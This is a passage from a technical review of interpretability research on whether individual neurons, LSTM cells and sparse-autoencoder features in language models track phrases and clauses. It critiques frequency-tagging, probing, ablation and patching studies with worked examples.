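Neurons that passed the permutation test in step 4 were spread almost evenly over the layers, so An and colleagues added step 5. They call a neuron that passes at 1 Hz a sentence neuron and one that passes at 2 Hz a phrase neuron. Some neurons pass at both frequencies.

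#### What a peak means

These names suggest that a phrase neuron stays active across a phrase, but a short calculation shows that it need not. Let a, b, c and d be a neuron's activations on the four words of a sentence, and suppose they are the same in every sentence. The Fourier transform multiplies the activations by a wave of the chosen frequency and adds up the products. At the phrase rate, the wave takes the values +1, −1, +1, −1 on the four words. The sentence rate requires two waves, with the values +1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, +1, 0, −1, because a single wave would miss some patterns. This gives the amplitudes

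phrase rate: |a − b + c − d|

sentence rate: √((a − c)² + (b − d)²)

| Activations | What the neuron might respond to | Sentence rate | Phrase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | the whole first phrase | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | the last word of each phrase | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | the first word of the sentence | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | everything | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 1, 2) | everything, but more strongly at the end of each phrase | 0 | 2 |

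A neuron that is equally active on both words of each phrase has a = b and c = d, so its phrase-rate amplitude is always zero. The method therefore never labels it a phrase neuron, even though this level profile is the clearest kind of span response. If the neuron is active throughout the first phrase and silent in the second, the method labels it a sentence neuron. A phrase neuron must respond differently to the two words of a phrase, which it can do by firing on only one of them.

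The pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) has a spectral peak at the phrase rate even though it repeats only once per sentence. Zhou, Melloni and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretations of Frequency Domain Analyses of Neural Entrainment*, explain that Fourier analysis breaks a periodic signal into harmonics, waves at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency. The phrase rate is twice the sentence rate, so it is a harmonic of the sentence rate.

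The permutation test uses only the real part of the Fourier value. If the text begins with the first word of a sentence, the real part at the sentence rate is proportional to a − c. A neuron that fires only on the first word therefore passes easily. One that fires only on the second word has the same amplitude but a real part of zero, so the test should miss it at 1 Hz.

#### What An and colleagues found

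All six models had neurons of each type. In the Chinese experiment, the sentence and phrase neurons made up at most 27% of the neurons in any layer of Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. They were most common in the early layers of the Gemma models, the middle layers of a Chinese-trained version of GPT-2, and the late layers of the Llama models and GLM-4.

An and colleagues suggest that the newer Gemma and Llama models may use fewer neurons for syntax, leaving more for other abilities. The cut-off in step 5 makes this hard to judge, because it is set relative to the other neurons in the comparison. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of neurons would be above the cut-off in any model, even an untrained one. A lower peak could mean that the selected neurons are spread over more layers.

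The layer results don't fit well with the idea that responses to phrases belong in the middle of a network, since only GPT-2 has its highest concentration there. But many of the Chinese phrases are single words. In "luòtuo yǐn shuǐ" ("camels drink water"), the first phrase is just "luòtuo" ("camel"). A neuron that marks the ends of two-syllable words could be mistaken for a phrase neuron, and such neurons would not be surprising early in a model. The pattern was also less clear when An and colleagues compared Chinese with English. GPT-2 had sentence or phrase neurons in almost every layer, and Gemma had them in both early and deep layers.

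Layers with many sentence neurons also tended to have many phrase neurons, with a correlation across layers of 0.91 in Llama 2, 0.89 in Llama 3.1 and 0.99 in GLM-4. An and colleagues found no such correlation across brain regions in recordings from electrodes implanted in 26 Chinese speakers, and they conclude that models combine the two levels while the brain separates them. The correlation in models may have a simpler explanation. A neuron that fires on one particular word of each four-word sentence has activity peaks at both the phrase and sentence rates. If such neurons were counted as both types, a layer with many of them would have high counts of both.

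#### Nouns or phrases?

In "pink toys hurt girls", both phrases end in a noun. A neuron that responds to nouns has the same activations, (0, 1, 0, 1), as a neuron that responds to the ends of phrases.

Frank and Yang had already raised this problem for the brain recordings. They represented each word with a vector of about 300 numbers, derived from the words that usually appear near it in a large collection of text. A word had the same vector in every sentence, and nothing in their model combined words into phrases. They applied the Fourier analysis to the sequence of vectors. The result had peaks at the word, phrase and sentence rates, much like the recordings, because nouns and verbs have different vectors and recurred at regular intervals. They got similar results when they replaced each vector with the word's most common class. Frank and Yang conclude that these peaks are not enough to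 show that the brain builds phrases, but they do not claim that it ignores them.

An and colleagues added their word-order control in response to this work. Shuffling the words of each sentence removes the regular spacing of nouns, which should remove any peaks it caused, but it also removes the phrases. A noun detector and a detector of phrase endings therefore both lose their rhythm in the shuffled text, and both can pass step 5. The control shows that a peak depends on word order, but not whether it comes from grammar or from word classes.

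Frank and Yang propose a better control for the sentence rate, which keeps the adjectives and verbs in place but replaces the nouns with random words of other classes. A peak at the sentence rate should disappear if it depends on real sentences, but a verb detector would still fire once every four words. This control can't test for noun detectors because it removes the nouns. Sentences such as "old dogs sleep soundly" could test for them, because the phrases still end at the second and fourth words, but only the second is a noun. A detector of phrase endings would keep the pattern (0, 1, 0, 1), with a peak only at the phrase rate. A noun detector would change to (0, 1, 0, 0), with equal amplitudes at the phrase and sentence rates.

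#### Longer sentences

An and colleagues also tried more natural sentences of eight or nine words, such as "Moonlight spilled gently across the ancient city walls", and Chinese sentences of eight or nine syllables. The eight-word sentences produced peaks at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, and the nine-word sentences produced them near 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. An and colleagues link these frequencies to groupings of different sizes. For example, they attribute the 1.33 Hz peak in Chinese to three-character phrases.

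However, we would expect the same harmonics from sentence length alone. At four words per second, an eight-word sentence repeats every two seconds, or at 0.5 Hz, and the four peaks are at the first four multiples of 0.5 Hz. A nine-word sentence repeats at 4/9 = 0.44 Hz, and its next multiples are 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. A neuron that fires only on the first word of each sentence would have all four peaks, even if the sentences shared no other structure. The phrases in these sentences do vary. "Waiter, two cups of hot green tea please" also has eight words, but its phrases begin and end in different places from those in the sentence about moonlight.

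In eight-word sentences from Wikipedia, the peaks were weaker and closer to those of the control. An and colleagues attributed this to irregular text, with abbreviations, fragments of references and mixed scripts. The natural sentences are a useful check that the peaks don't require a four-word template, but they can't show that neurons follow phrases of varying length. Frequency analysis is poorly suited to testing this because such phrases have no fixed rhythm. Parsing the natural sentences and measuring each neuron's boundary alignment would be more direct.

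### The clause-continuation neuron

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose behavior sounds much closer to a span response. He labels it "clausal continuation" and reports that, in 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, it fires on words such as "and" and "but" and in the middle of clauses, but does not fire at clause boundaries.

The neuron fires on 88.4% of tokens, so it will have high coverage on almost any span. A neuron that fired on 88.4% of tokens at random would cover all eight tokens of our relative clause 37% of the time. The 11.6% of tokens on which the neuron does not fire are more informative. We would want to know how many of these are at clause boundaries, and how many clause boundaries have such a token. Balogh selected the neuron partly by comparing how often it fires on different classes of token, but that comparison does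 not answer either question.

Some of Balogh's other observations are hard to reconcile with the label. "But" often opens a new clause, yet the neuron fires on it. The neuron is also one of seven that he groups together because they are active on most ordinary text. All seven fire together mainly on punctuation marks and short grammatical words, so this neuron must fire on a lot of punctuation. It may be silent only at certain kinds of clause boundary, or mainly at larger breaks. The tokens on which none of the seven fire include many paragraph breaks and rare pieces of words.

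Balogh's threshold could also affect where the neuron seems silent. He counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above 0.1 or below −0.1. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is a smooth version of the ReLU that dips to about −0.17 for some negative inputs. An input between roughly −1.5 and −0.25 therefore counts as firing, while an input of zero does not. Separating positive from negative activations would show whether the neuron is strongly active through a clause or just slightly negative for part of it.

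The same paper contains pairs of sentences that would make a good test of whether the clause-continuation neuron follows grammar. One pair is "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". Neither has a comma after the opening clause. "Struggled" can't take an object, so the clause must end before "the vet". After "scratched", "the vet" could be what the dog scratched, until "took" shows that a new clause has begun. If the neuron follows grammar, it should be more likely to go silent before or at "the vet" in the first sentence than in the second.

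Balogh used 15 such pairs to study a different neuron, which responded almost identically in both versions. He also measured GPT-2's surprisal at the word that settles the structure, such as "took". According to his summary, surprisal was higher after verbs like "scratched" in 10 of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits, which would suggest that GPT-2 uses the verb to find the clause boundary. But in the values he lists for the individual pairs, surprisal is higher after these verbs in only 8 of 15, and the median difference is 0.3 bits. The sentences are still useful for testing neurons, but the surprisal results are weak evidence that GPT-2 finds the boundary without a comma.

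Balogh describes five other neurons in the same layer as detectors of paragraph and clause boundaries. One fires on about 4% of tokens and responds to paragraph breaks. These neurons mark boundaries rather than respond to whole phrases or clauses. All these results come from one small model and one kind of text.

### Units matched to parse trees

*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) used phrase structure directly. It studied convolutional networks for translation and text classification, not language models. These networks process text one character at a time with filters that slide along it, and a unit was the output of one filter.

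For each unit, Na and colleagues found the training sentences with the highest average activation and parsed them. Every word, phrase and smaller part of a word in these sentences became a candidate for what the unit responded to. The candidates from "John hit the balls" include "balls", "the balls" and "hit the balls". The researchers repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence ("the balls the balls the balls…"), gave this text to the network and recorded the unit's average activation. They kept the three candidates with the highest averages. For example, one unit's list consisted of words related to law, and another's included "should", "would" and "not".

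The method sensibly separates phrases from words by comparing a unit's average activation on repeated copies of each. A unit that responds only to "sonata" should have a higher average on "sonata sonata sonata" than on "a slow sonata a slow sonata", because the word makes up more of the text. If a phrase ranks above each of its words, the unit probably depends on the combination. In all the datasets, text containing the words and phrases chosen for a unit also activated it more strongly than random sentences did.

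The parser only supplies the candidate phrases, and the experiment doesn't test whether activity begins and ends with them. Averaging activity over the text hides where it rises and falls, and repeating a phrase removes the words that would normally surround it. Sajjad and colleagues add that the repeated text is often ungrammatical, so the method may pick out units that respond to repetition.

### Boundaries in groups of neurons

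A model could also represent phrase boundaries across many units together. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) tested whether the boundaries can be read from whole vectors. They studied BERT and three related models, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT, using English sentences that linguists had divided into phrases by hand.

In one task, a simple classifier used a word's vector to predict whether the word was at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the shortest phrase containing it, or formed a phrase by itself. In "a slow sonata", the correct answers are beginning, middle and end. In another task, the classifier used the vectors of two words to predict the type of the shortest phrase containing both. For "studied" and "years" in the cellist sentence, this is a verb phrase.

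The classifiers using RoBERTa's vectors were right 95.9% of the time on the first task and 84.4% on the second. Arps and colleagues then tested a BERT model with random weights. Its vectors still identify each word, but it has not learned to use context. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points lower on both tasks. The researchers had removed punctuation, so the classifiers could not have relied on commas and full stops.

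They also replaced a third or two-thirds of the words with others that appear in the same grammatical role, turning "the Dutch publishing group" into "a Dutch snaking group". When two-thirds of the words in both the training and test sentences were replaced, accuracy on the first task was still 90.2%. This is good evidence that the vectors contain grammatical information that doesn't depend on meaning. But the replacements keep the same word classes, so a classifier could still use the fact that nouns often end phrases.

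These results also come from BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which have an advantage over the causal models we are mainly interested in because they can use the words after a position as well as those before it. At "years" in the cellist sentence, all three can already use "played" as a sign that the relative clause is over, while a causal model can only predict its end.

The middle layers gave the best results, consistent with the argument for them. For naming phrases, layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa's twelve did better than all the layers combined, and so did layers 6 to 8 of BERT. Arps and colleagues attribute the decline in the last layers to the influence of the training task.

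They then ranked neurons by how much the classifiers relied on them. Here a neuron is any coordinate of a layer's output, as in Sajjad and colleagues' broad definition. On the first task, 20 to 30% of the neurons matched the accuracy of the full set, with little difference between the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked ones and a random selection. The information is therefore largely duplicated across many neurons, and the model doesn't need a dedicated neuron for phrase boundaries.

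This doesn't rule out a feature for them. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so each label it can assign corresponds to a direction, much like an SAE feature's encoder. But the classifier learned its directions from labelled phrases, while an SAE is trained without labels, so it could easily divide this information among features for particular kinds of phrase or particular words.

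### Changes at the end of a sentence

In causal models, there is some evidence that the whole vector changes in a characteristic way at sentence boundaries. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through Qwen3-4B and measured how its vectors changed from word to word. They measured the following:

- the angle between the vectors of successive words, which shows how much the vector changes from one word to the next
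- curvature, which is how sharply the path through these vectors turns
- local dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby vectors differ from one another

Local dimensionality was highest at the last word of a sentence. Curvature rose just before that word, fell to its lowest point at the word itself, and then recovered. The largest change between successive vectors came one step later, on entering the next sentence, which was also when the next word was hardest for the model to predict.

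The last word of a sentence differs from other words in many ways, so He and colleagues checked whether three other variables could explain the results. These were the number of grammatical connections that a later word must complete, the word's distance from the earlier words it connects to, and how much its meaning differs from that of the previous four words. They then added a variable for whether the word ended a sentence. This considerably improved predictions of curvature and local dimensionality, but improved predictions of the size of the change between vectors and of how unexpected the next word was much less. The last word of a sentence therefore seems to affect the model's vectors in ways that these three variables don't explain.

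These measures combine all the coordinates of a vector, so they can't show whether a few units switch at the boundary or thousands change slightly. They also concern the ends of sentences, where written stories have a full stop or similar mark. The regression had no separate variable for punctuation, so punctuation could explain some of the change. It may not explain all of it, because Skrill and Norman-Haignere found signs of sentence boundaries in GPT-2 without any punctuation. Removing the punctuation from the stories would show how much of the change in Qwen3-4B depends on it, and repeating the measurements at the ends of relative clauses would test whether smaller units of grammar have the same effect.

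## Whether models use clause-tracking units

A unit's activity can match a clause perfectly without affecting the model's output. An and colleagues picked out phrase neurons because their activity repeated at the rate of phrases, and Arps and colleagues trained classifiers to read phrase boundaries from a model's vectors. Neither method shows that the model would behave differently without those neurons or that information. A classifier can detect information that is only a by-product of some other computation and that the model doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output.

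### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching, which Tigges and colleagues used to test commas, replaces it with the activation that the unit has on another text. A common test for both is whether a verb agrees with its subject when a clause comes between them:

The(1) cellist(2) who(3) met(4) the(5) dancers(6) plays(7)

"Plays" has to agree with "cellist", although the plural "dancers" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "dancers" an attractor, because people who mistakenly write "play" here have usually made the verb agree with it. "Met" has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so it doesn't indicate which form the later verb should take. A transformer predicts that verb from its vector at "dancers", where we can compare the probabilities of "plays" and "play".

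The model needs to represent that "cellist" is singular and that "dancers" belongs to the relative clause and is not the subject of the coming verb. A unit that tracks the relative clause could help with the second task. If the model relies on such a unit, ablating it should cause more agreement errors in this sentence, but not in "The cellist plays", which has no relative clause.

For patching, researchers usually make the second text by changing the number of the original sentence's subject, as in "The cellists who met the dancers". They record a unit's activation on this text and copy it into the run on the original sentence. If "play" becomes more likely, the unit carries information about the subject's number. But researchers can't use this comparison to find a unit that only tracks the clause. Both sentences have the same relative clause, so the unit has the same activation in both,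 and patching it changes nothing even if the model depends on it. To find such a unit, researchers need to use ablation or a second text with a different structure.

Researchers can also patch a unit on only some tokens. Suppose a unit represents the subject's number and is active on every token of the relative clause. The model might use all of that activity or only a little of it. The table shows how patching would affect the verb in three cases.

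| Tokens patched | Model uses only the activity at "dancers" | Model also copies the number from "who" to "dancers" | Model uses activity from the whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| who | none | some | some |
| met, the | none | none | some |
| dancers | large | large | large |

In the left-hand case, the unit has a coverage of 4/4, but three of its four activations don't affect the verb. So even a successful patch on the whole sentence doesn't show that the model uses the unit throughout the clause.

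An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because another unit may do the same job. This is likely, since Arps and colleagues found that information about phrase boundaries is duplicated across many neurons. An ablation that does have an effect can also mislead. If a unit's activation is normally around 5, setting it to zero may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to clauses. Good experiments therefore ablate random units for comparison and check that the damage is specific to the behaviour being studied.

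### Cells that hold a value

The clearest examples of units that stay active across a clause come from recurrent networks, mainly a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one word or character at a time, and each of its cells stores a value:

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

Here c(t) is the value after word t, and g(t) is a new value the cell could store. At each word, the network computes f(t), the fraction of the old value that the cell keeps, and i(t), the fraction of the new value that it adds. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a cell stores 1 at "cellist" to mark a singular subject. If f is 1 and i is 0 for the next four words, the cell still holds 1 at "dancers". If f is 0.9 instead, the value falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

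A transformer neuron can't hold a value in this way because its formula has no c(t−1) term. Holding one is also less necessary in a transformer, since attention at "dancers" can read the vector at "cellist" directly. In an LSTM, the network's state has to carry the grammatical number of "cellist" through every word in between. Cells that hold a value are therefore much less surprising in an LSTM, and finding them is only weak evidence that transformers have something similar.

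*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) examines LSTMs that read text one character at a time. It reports cells that track quotation marks, brackets and line length. A cell that tracks quotations has to distinguish characters inside a quotation from those outside, so its activity is a kind of span response, although visible marks show where the span begins and ends. The paper also compares LSTMs with models that see only a fixed number of preceding characters, and traces the LSTMs' advantage to long-range structure. This suggests that the networks use long-range information, but it does not show which cells they depend on.

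#### Number units and syntax units

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an English model with 1,300 units, trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. They ablated one unit at a time and tested the model on sentences such as "The boy near the car smiles", with every combination of singular and plural nouns.

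Two units stored the subject's number until the verb, even when a noun of the other number came in between. Ablating either unit reduced the accuracy of long-distance subject-verb agreement towards chance, one only for singular subjects and the other only for plural subjects. Agreement over short distances survived, and ablating any other unit had no comparable effect.

Lakretz and colleagues also found units whose activity reflected sentence structure. The activity of one syntax unit followed the link between the main subject and its verb in several kinds of sentence. Such units partly control the number units, which lets the network store the subject's grammatical number and release it at the verb. Only the two number units had a large effect when ablated, so the evidence for the syntax unit comes more from its activity and connections.

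In the cellist sentence, both the singular unit and the syntax unit should stay active from "cellist" to "dancers", which covers the whole relative clause. They would also stay active through any other phrase in that position, such as "near the car", because they respond to a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, not to relative clauses in particular.

A classifier's success can be misleading, because it may be decoding grammatical number from units that cannot handle agreement across a clause. In the same network, Lakretz and colleagues removed the two number units and could still decode number from the others. But these remaining units switch to the number of each new noun or verb. At "dancers" they would indicate a plural, whereas choosing "plays" requires the number of its singular subject.

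A network with one singular unit and one plural unit should also fail in a predictable way. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the outer verb "know" must agree with "boys", and the inner verb "watches" with "father". If the number units are already storing the number of "boys", they can't also store that of "father". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this on an Italian LSTM in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, after confirming that it too handled agreement with very few units. As they had predicted, it did well on the outer verb but scored below chance on the inner one. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

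Lakretz and colleagues used what they knew about particular units to predict a new error, which is unusually good evidence that the network depends on those units. The evidence is weaker for the syntax units, which they did not look for in the Italian model.

### Agreement neurons in transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took the question to transformers, mainly GPT-2 in five sizes. They used 300 sentence openings for each type of sentence. In some the verb came right after its subject, and in others adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause came in between. For each sentence they computed

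y = probability of the wrong verb form ÷ probability of the right one

They then changed the number of the subject, recorded what a neuron's activation would have been, and patched it into the original run. The neuron's effect is

effect = (y after patching ÷ y before patching) − 1

Suppose the probabilities of "play" and "plays" are 0.02 and 0.10, so their ratio y is 0.2. If patching one neuron raises y to 0.3, its effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. A neuron with no influence has an effect of zero. "Neuron" is used here in the broad sense of a coordinate of a layer's output vector, so each layer has between 768 and 1,600 neurons.

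Finlayson and colleagues averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything came between the subject and verb, the effects peaked in the initial word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero near the output. The later peak was absent in a GPT-2 model with random weights, so it must come from training.

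The upper-middle peak appears when other words separate the subject from its verb, whether or not there is a clause boundary between them, so it is not a sign of clause tracking. A single adverb was enough to produce it, as in "The kids gently admire". When the verb was inside a relative clause but next to its subject, as in "The friend that the lawyers like", the effects followed the other pattern.

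There was some sign that neurons were sensitive to the type of structure. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, the sentence types that shared the most top neurons tended to be those that Finlayson and colleagues had judged most similar in grammar. However, they chose this layer because it matched their judgements best, so the match is probably weaker in a typical layer.

#### Controls and other languages

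In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) tested whether neurons like these simply respond to words that often occur together. As controls, they used pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", and typical descriptions such as a red apple. The 30 neurons with the largest effects on English agreement had almost no overlap with the top neurons for these controls. The overlap between different types of agreement sentence was much larger.

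Mueller and colleagues studied English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and found the same two layer patterns in each. In XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word as GPT-2 does, different languages shared some of their top neurons, though most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the languages shared few top neurons.

They also patched growing sets of neurons in XGLM, starting with the most influential. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the combined effect peaked at around 5 to 20% of the neurons and then declined. When a relative clause separated the subject and verb, almost every added group of neurons increased the effect. Agreement across the clause therefore seemed to involve most of the neurons, compared with just two units in the English LSTM.

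Part of this contrast may come from what the researchers counted as a neuron. If the subject's grammatical number corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that is not aligned with any coordinate, changing the number will require changing many coordinates at once. The number could still depend on a few units in the MLP's hidden layer or on a few SAE features.

Both studies measured how neurons affect the verb but did not follow their activations from word to word. A neuron could have a large effect by acting only at "dancers", just before the verb. Both studies also compared sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, so a unit that only tracked the relative clause would have an effect of zero. The neurons they found are agreement neurons, and there is no evidence that they stay active through the clause.

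### Clause features and competing readings

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched for circuits of SAE features instead of neurons. A circuit in this sense is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour of the model. Their agreement tests include sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. To judge a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute

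faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

For agreement, the score can be how much the model favours "plays" over "play". If the score is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full behaviour.

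A feature can earn its place in a circuit by mattering on a single token, so a relative-clause feature in a circuit need not be active throughout the clause. A later study used SAEs from Marks and colleagues to look at where such features fire. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. One of their openings is:

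After the politician signed the bill

Most readers of "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the thing he signed and expect a comma next. But the clause could also end at "signed", with "the bill" as the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was law". The probabilities of a comma and of "was" therefore indicate which reading is more likely under the model. Tests like this suit clause-tracking units better than changing the subject's number does, because the next word depends directly on where the clause ends.

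Hanna and Mueller also tested Pythia-70m on openings such as "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be what he knew or the subject of a new clause. They used 24 sentences of each type. Pythia gave the higher probability to the comma after "the bill", but to "was" after "the song".

Ablating tens of thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Hanna and Mueller estimated each feature's effect as

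effect ≈ a × slope of the score with respect to a

where a is the feature's activation and the score is the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. The slope can change as a falls to zero, so they averaged it over several values of a on the way. They then read through examples for all the features above a cut-off, 65 for the politician type and 155 for the guitarist type.

Most of these features detect particular words, and one fires only on "the", a word that has no bearing on which reading is right. The upper layers also have features for grammar. One in layer 4 fires on words where a subordinate clause could end, given the text so far. One in layer 3 fires on subjects of clauses like the one that could follow "knew", and another in layer 4 fires mainly on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases.

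Hanna and Mueller then changed these features directly to make Pythia treat "the bill" as a new subject. At "bill", they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object and end-of-clause features to zero. They also set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 at "signed". On average, these changes shifted Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". Corresponding changes in the guitarist sentences also reversed the preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case.

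A reversal is a large effect, and the comparison with random features shows that it isn't caused by general damage to the model. But an activation of 2.0 is far above the usual level. In the ambiguous sentences, the features for each reading averaged between 0.27 and 0.41, though these averages may include inactive features. The experiment shows that the features can change which structure Pythia prefers, but it may exaggerate how much they contribute at their usual strength.

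The circuits are also incomplete. The circuit for the politician sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that on its own it produced 3.48 times the full model's effect, presumably because it lacked features that push the other way. The circuit for the guitarist sentences had a faithfulness of 0.20. Getting faithfulness close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features.

These features respond to particular words, such as a subject, an object or the possible last word of a clause. By our definition, the end-of-clause feature is a boundary marker, not a span response. So the best evidence that a transformer uses clause features concerns clause edges and nearby nouns.

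#### Two readings at once

In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading had activations above zero. Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to predict how the verb and the final noun were related, and the probes gave some probability to both readings in every layer but the last, where they worked poorly. A feature for the end of a clause may therefore be active on a word where the clause turns out not to end. Anyone measuring its boundary alignment should compare it with the places where a clause could plausibly have ended, as well as those where one did.

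A model may use such features for one task but not another. Hanna and Mueller gave a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked, "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. The features that affected its answers had almost no overlap with those that had affected its next-word predictions, and manipulating the subject and object features changed its accuracy very little. Many of the important features simply promoted "Yes" or "No". The evidence that models use clause features therefore comes from next-word prediction and may not extend to answering questions about a sentence's meaning.

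### Grammar units in larger models

More recent studies have tested many kinds of grammar at once. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a set of minimal pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose activation at the last token differed most between correct and incorrect sentences.

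The units were chosen on half of the pairs and ablated on the other half. Ablation made the models less likely to prefer the correct sentence, lowering accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma 3. Without Gemma and Mistral, which had the two largest drops, the average is 3.9 points.

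Different types of agreement shared some units. About 23% of the units for subject-verb agreement were also selected for other types of agreement, such as "these books" or "the girl saw herself", compared with 7% for grammatical phenomena that don't involve agreement. No model had a unit that was selected for all 67 phenomena, so there was no sign of a general grammar unit.

As a check, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences to change the meaning without breaking grammatical rules. The units that responded to this change overlapped 13.33% with the agreement units. That is less than the overlap between types of agreement, but more than the overlap with other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything odd in a sentence.

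The units also overlapped between languages. In Gemma, the overlap for agreement was about 10% between English and Russian, but only 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46.

The selection method makes these units poor candidates for clause trackers. The relative clause is identical in a pair such as "The cellist who met the dancers plays" and the same sentence with "play", so a unit that only tracked the clause would respond the same way to both. The last token also comes after the clause has ended, so a unit could qualify by detecting the wrong verb there without having been active on "who met the dancers".

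#### Negative activations

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use the negative pre-activations of MLP neurons, which are neurons in the narrow sense. A pre-activation is the sum w·x + b before the nonlinear function is applied. The ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, but the smoother functions in most current models let small negative values through.

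The researchers concentrated on neurons that give very different values to similar inputs. These neurons are easy to find because the distribution of their pre-activations is far from a bell curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers took the top 1% in each layer and set their negative pre-activations to zero.

This made the models worse at predicting text in general, so a drop in grammatical accuracy might only have reflected that broader damage. Kong and colleagues therefore did the same to the neurons least like the chosen ones, adding more until general prediction was equally bad. This required between 20% and 50% of the neurons in each layer. Only the original 1% caused large drops in accuracy on BLiMP and on a second set of grammatical tests. This is a stricter control than an equal number of random neurons, because it compares models equally damaged overall.

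The extra errors in Llama were concentrated on punctuation and on words such as determiners and auxiliary verbs. The early layers mattered most, which doesn't fit the simple view that the middle layers handle grammar. The researchers also examined one neuron in Pythia 1.4B and found that it separates words like "for" and "the" by taking different negative values for them.

That neuron distinguishes individual words, many of which happen to open phrases. Kong and colleagues did not test whether any of these neurons keeps a steady value through a clause. Their result still affects how to look for such a neuron, because a search that counts only positive activations when measuring coverage could miss one that is negative throughout a clause and affects the output.

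### Neurons or features in a circuit

Arora and colleagues used the agreement tests of Marks and colleagues to compare neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Completeness should be close to zero. A high value means the rest of the model can perform the task without the circuit, as expected if the information is duplicated.

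The circuits of about 200 neurons also scored nearly perfectly on completeness, and were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Agreement therefore need not involve most of the network when researchers measure neurons in the MLP's hidden layer, although the XGLM results seemed to suggest that it does. But the results come from different models, and the figure is an average over four sentence types. Only two of these separate the subject from the verb, one with a relative clause and one with a prepositional phrase.

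SAEs also have a practical disadvantage here, because the part of a vector they fail to reconstruct can affect the output without belonging to any feature. Arora and colleagues had to include this error as a separate component in their SAE circuits, which isn't necessary in circuits made of neurons.

The circuits count a neuron separately at each token, so a neuron that mattered on all four words of "who met the dancers" would take up four of a circuit's roughly 200 places. This makes the circuits a good place to look for units that the model uses throughout a clause, since such units would appear at several neighbouring tokens.

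The tests would still miss a unit that tracks only the clause. Arora and colleagues ablated a neuron by setting it to its average activation over the sentences in a test. If every sentence has a relative clause in the same place, a clause-tracking unit's average activation is the same as its normal activation. Ablating it then has no effect, so it isn't counted as part of the circuit even though the model uses it. Averaging over sentences with and without relative clauses would solve this. One could then ablate the unit only on "who met the" and see whether the model still prefers "plays".

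## Features trained to persist across tokens

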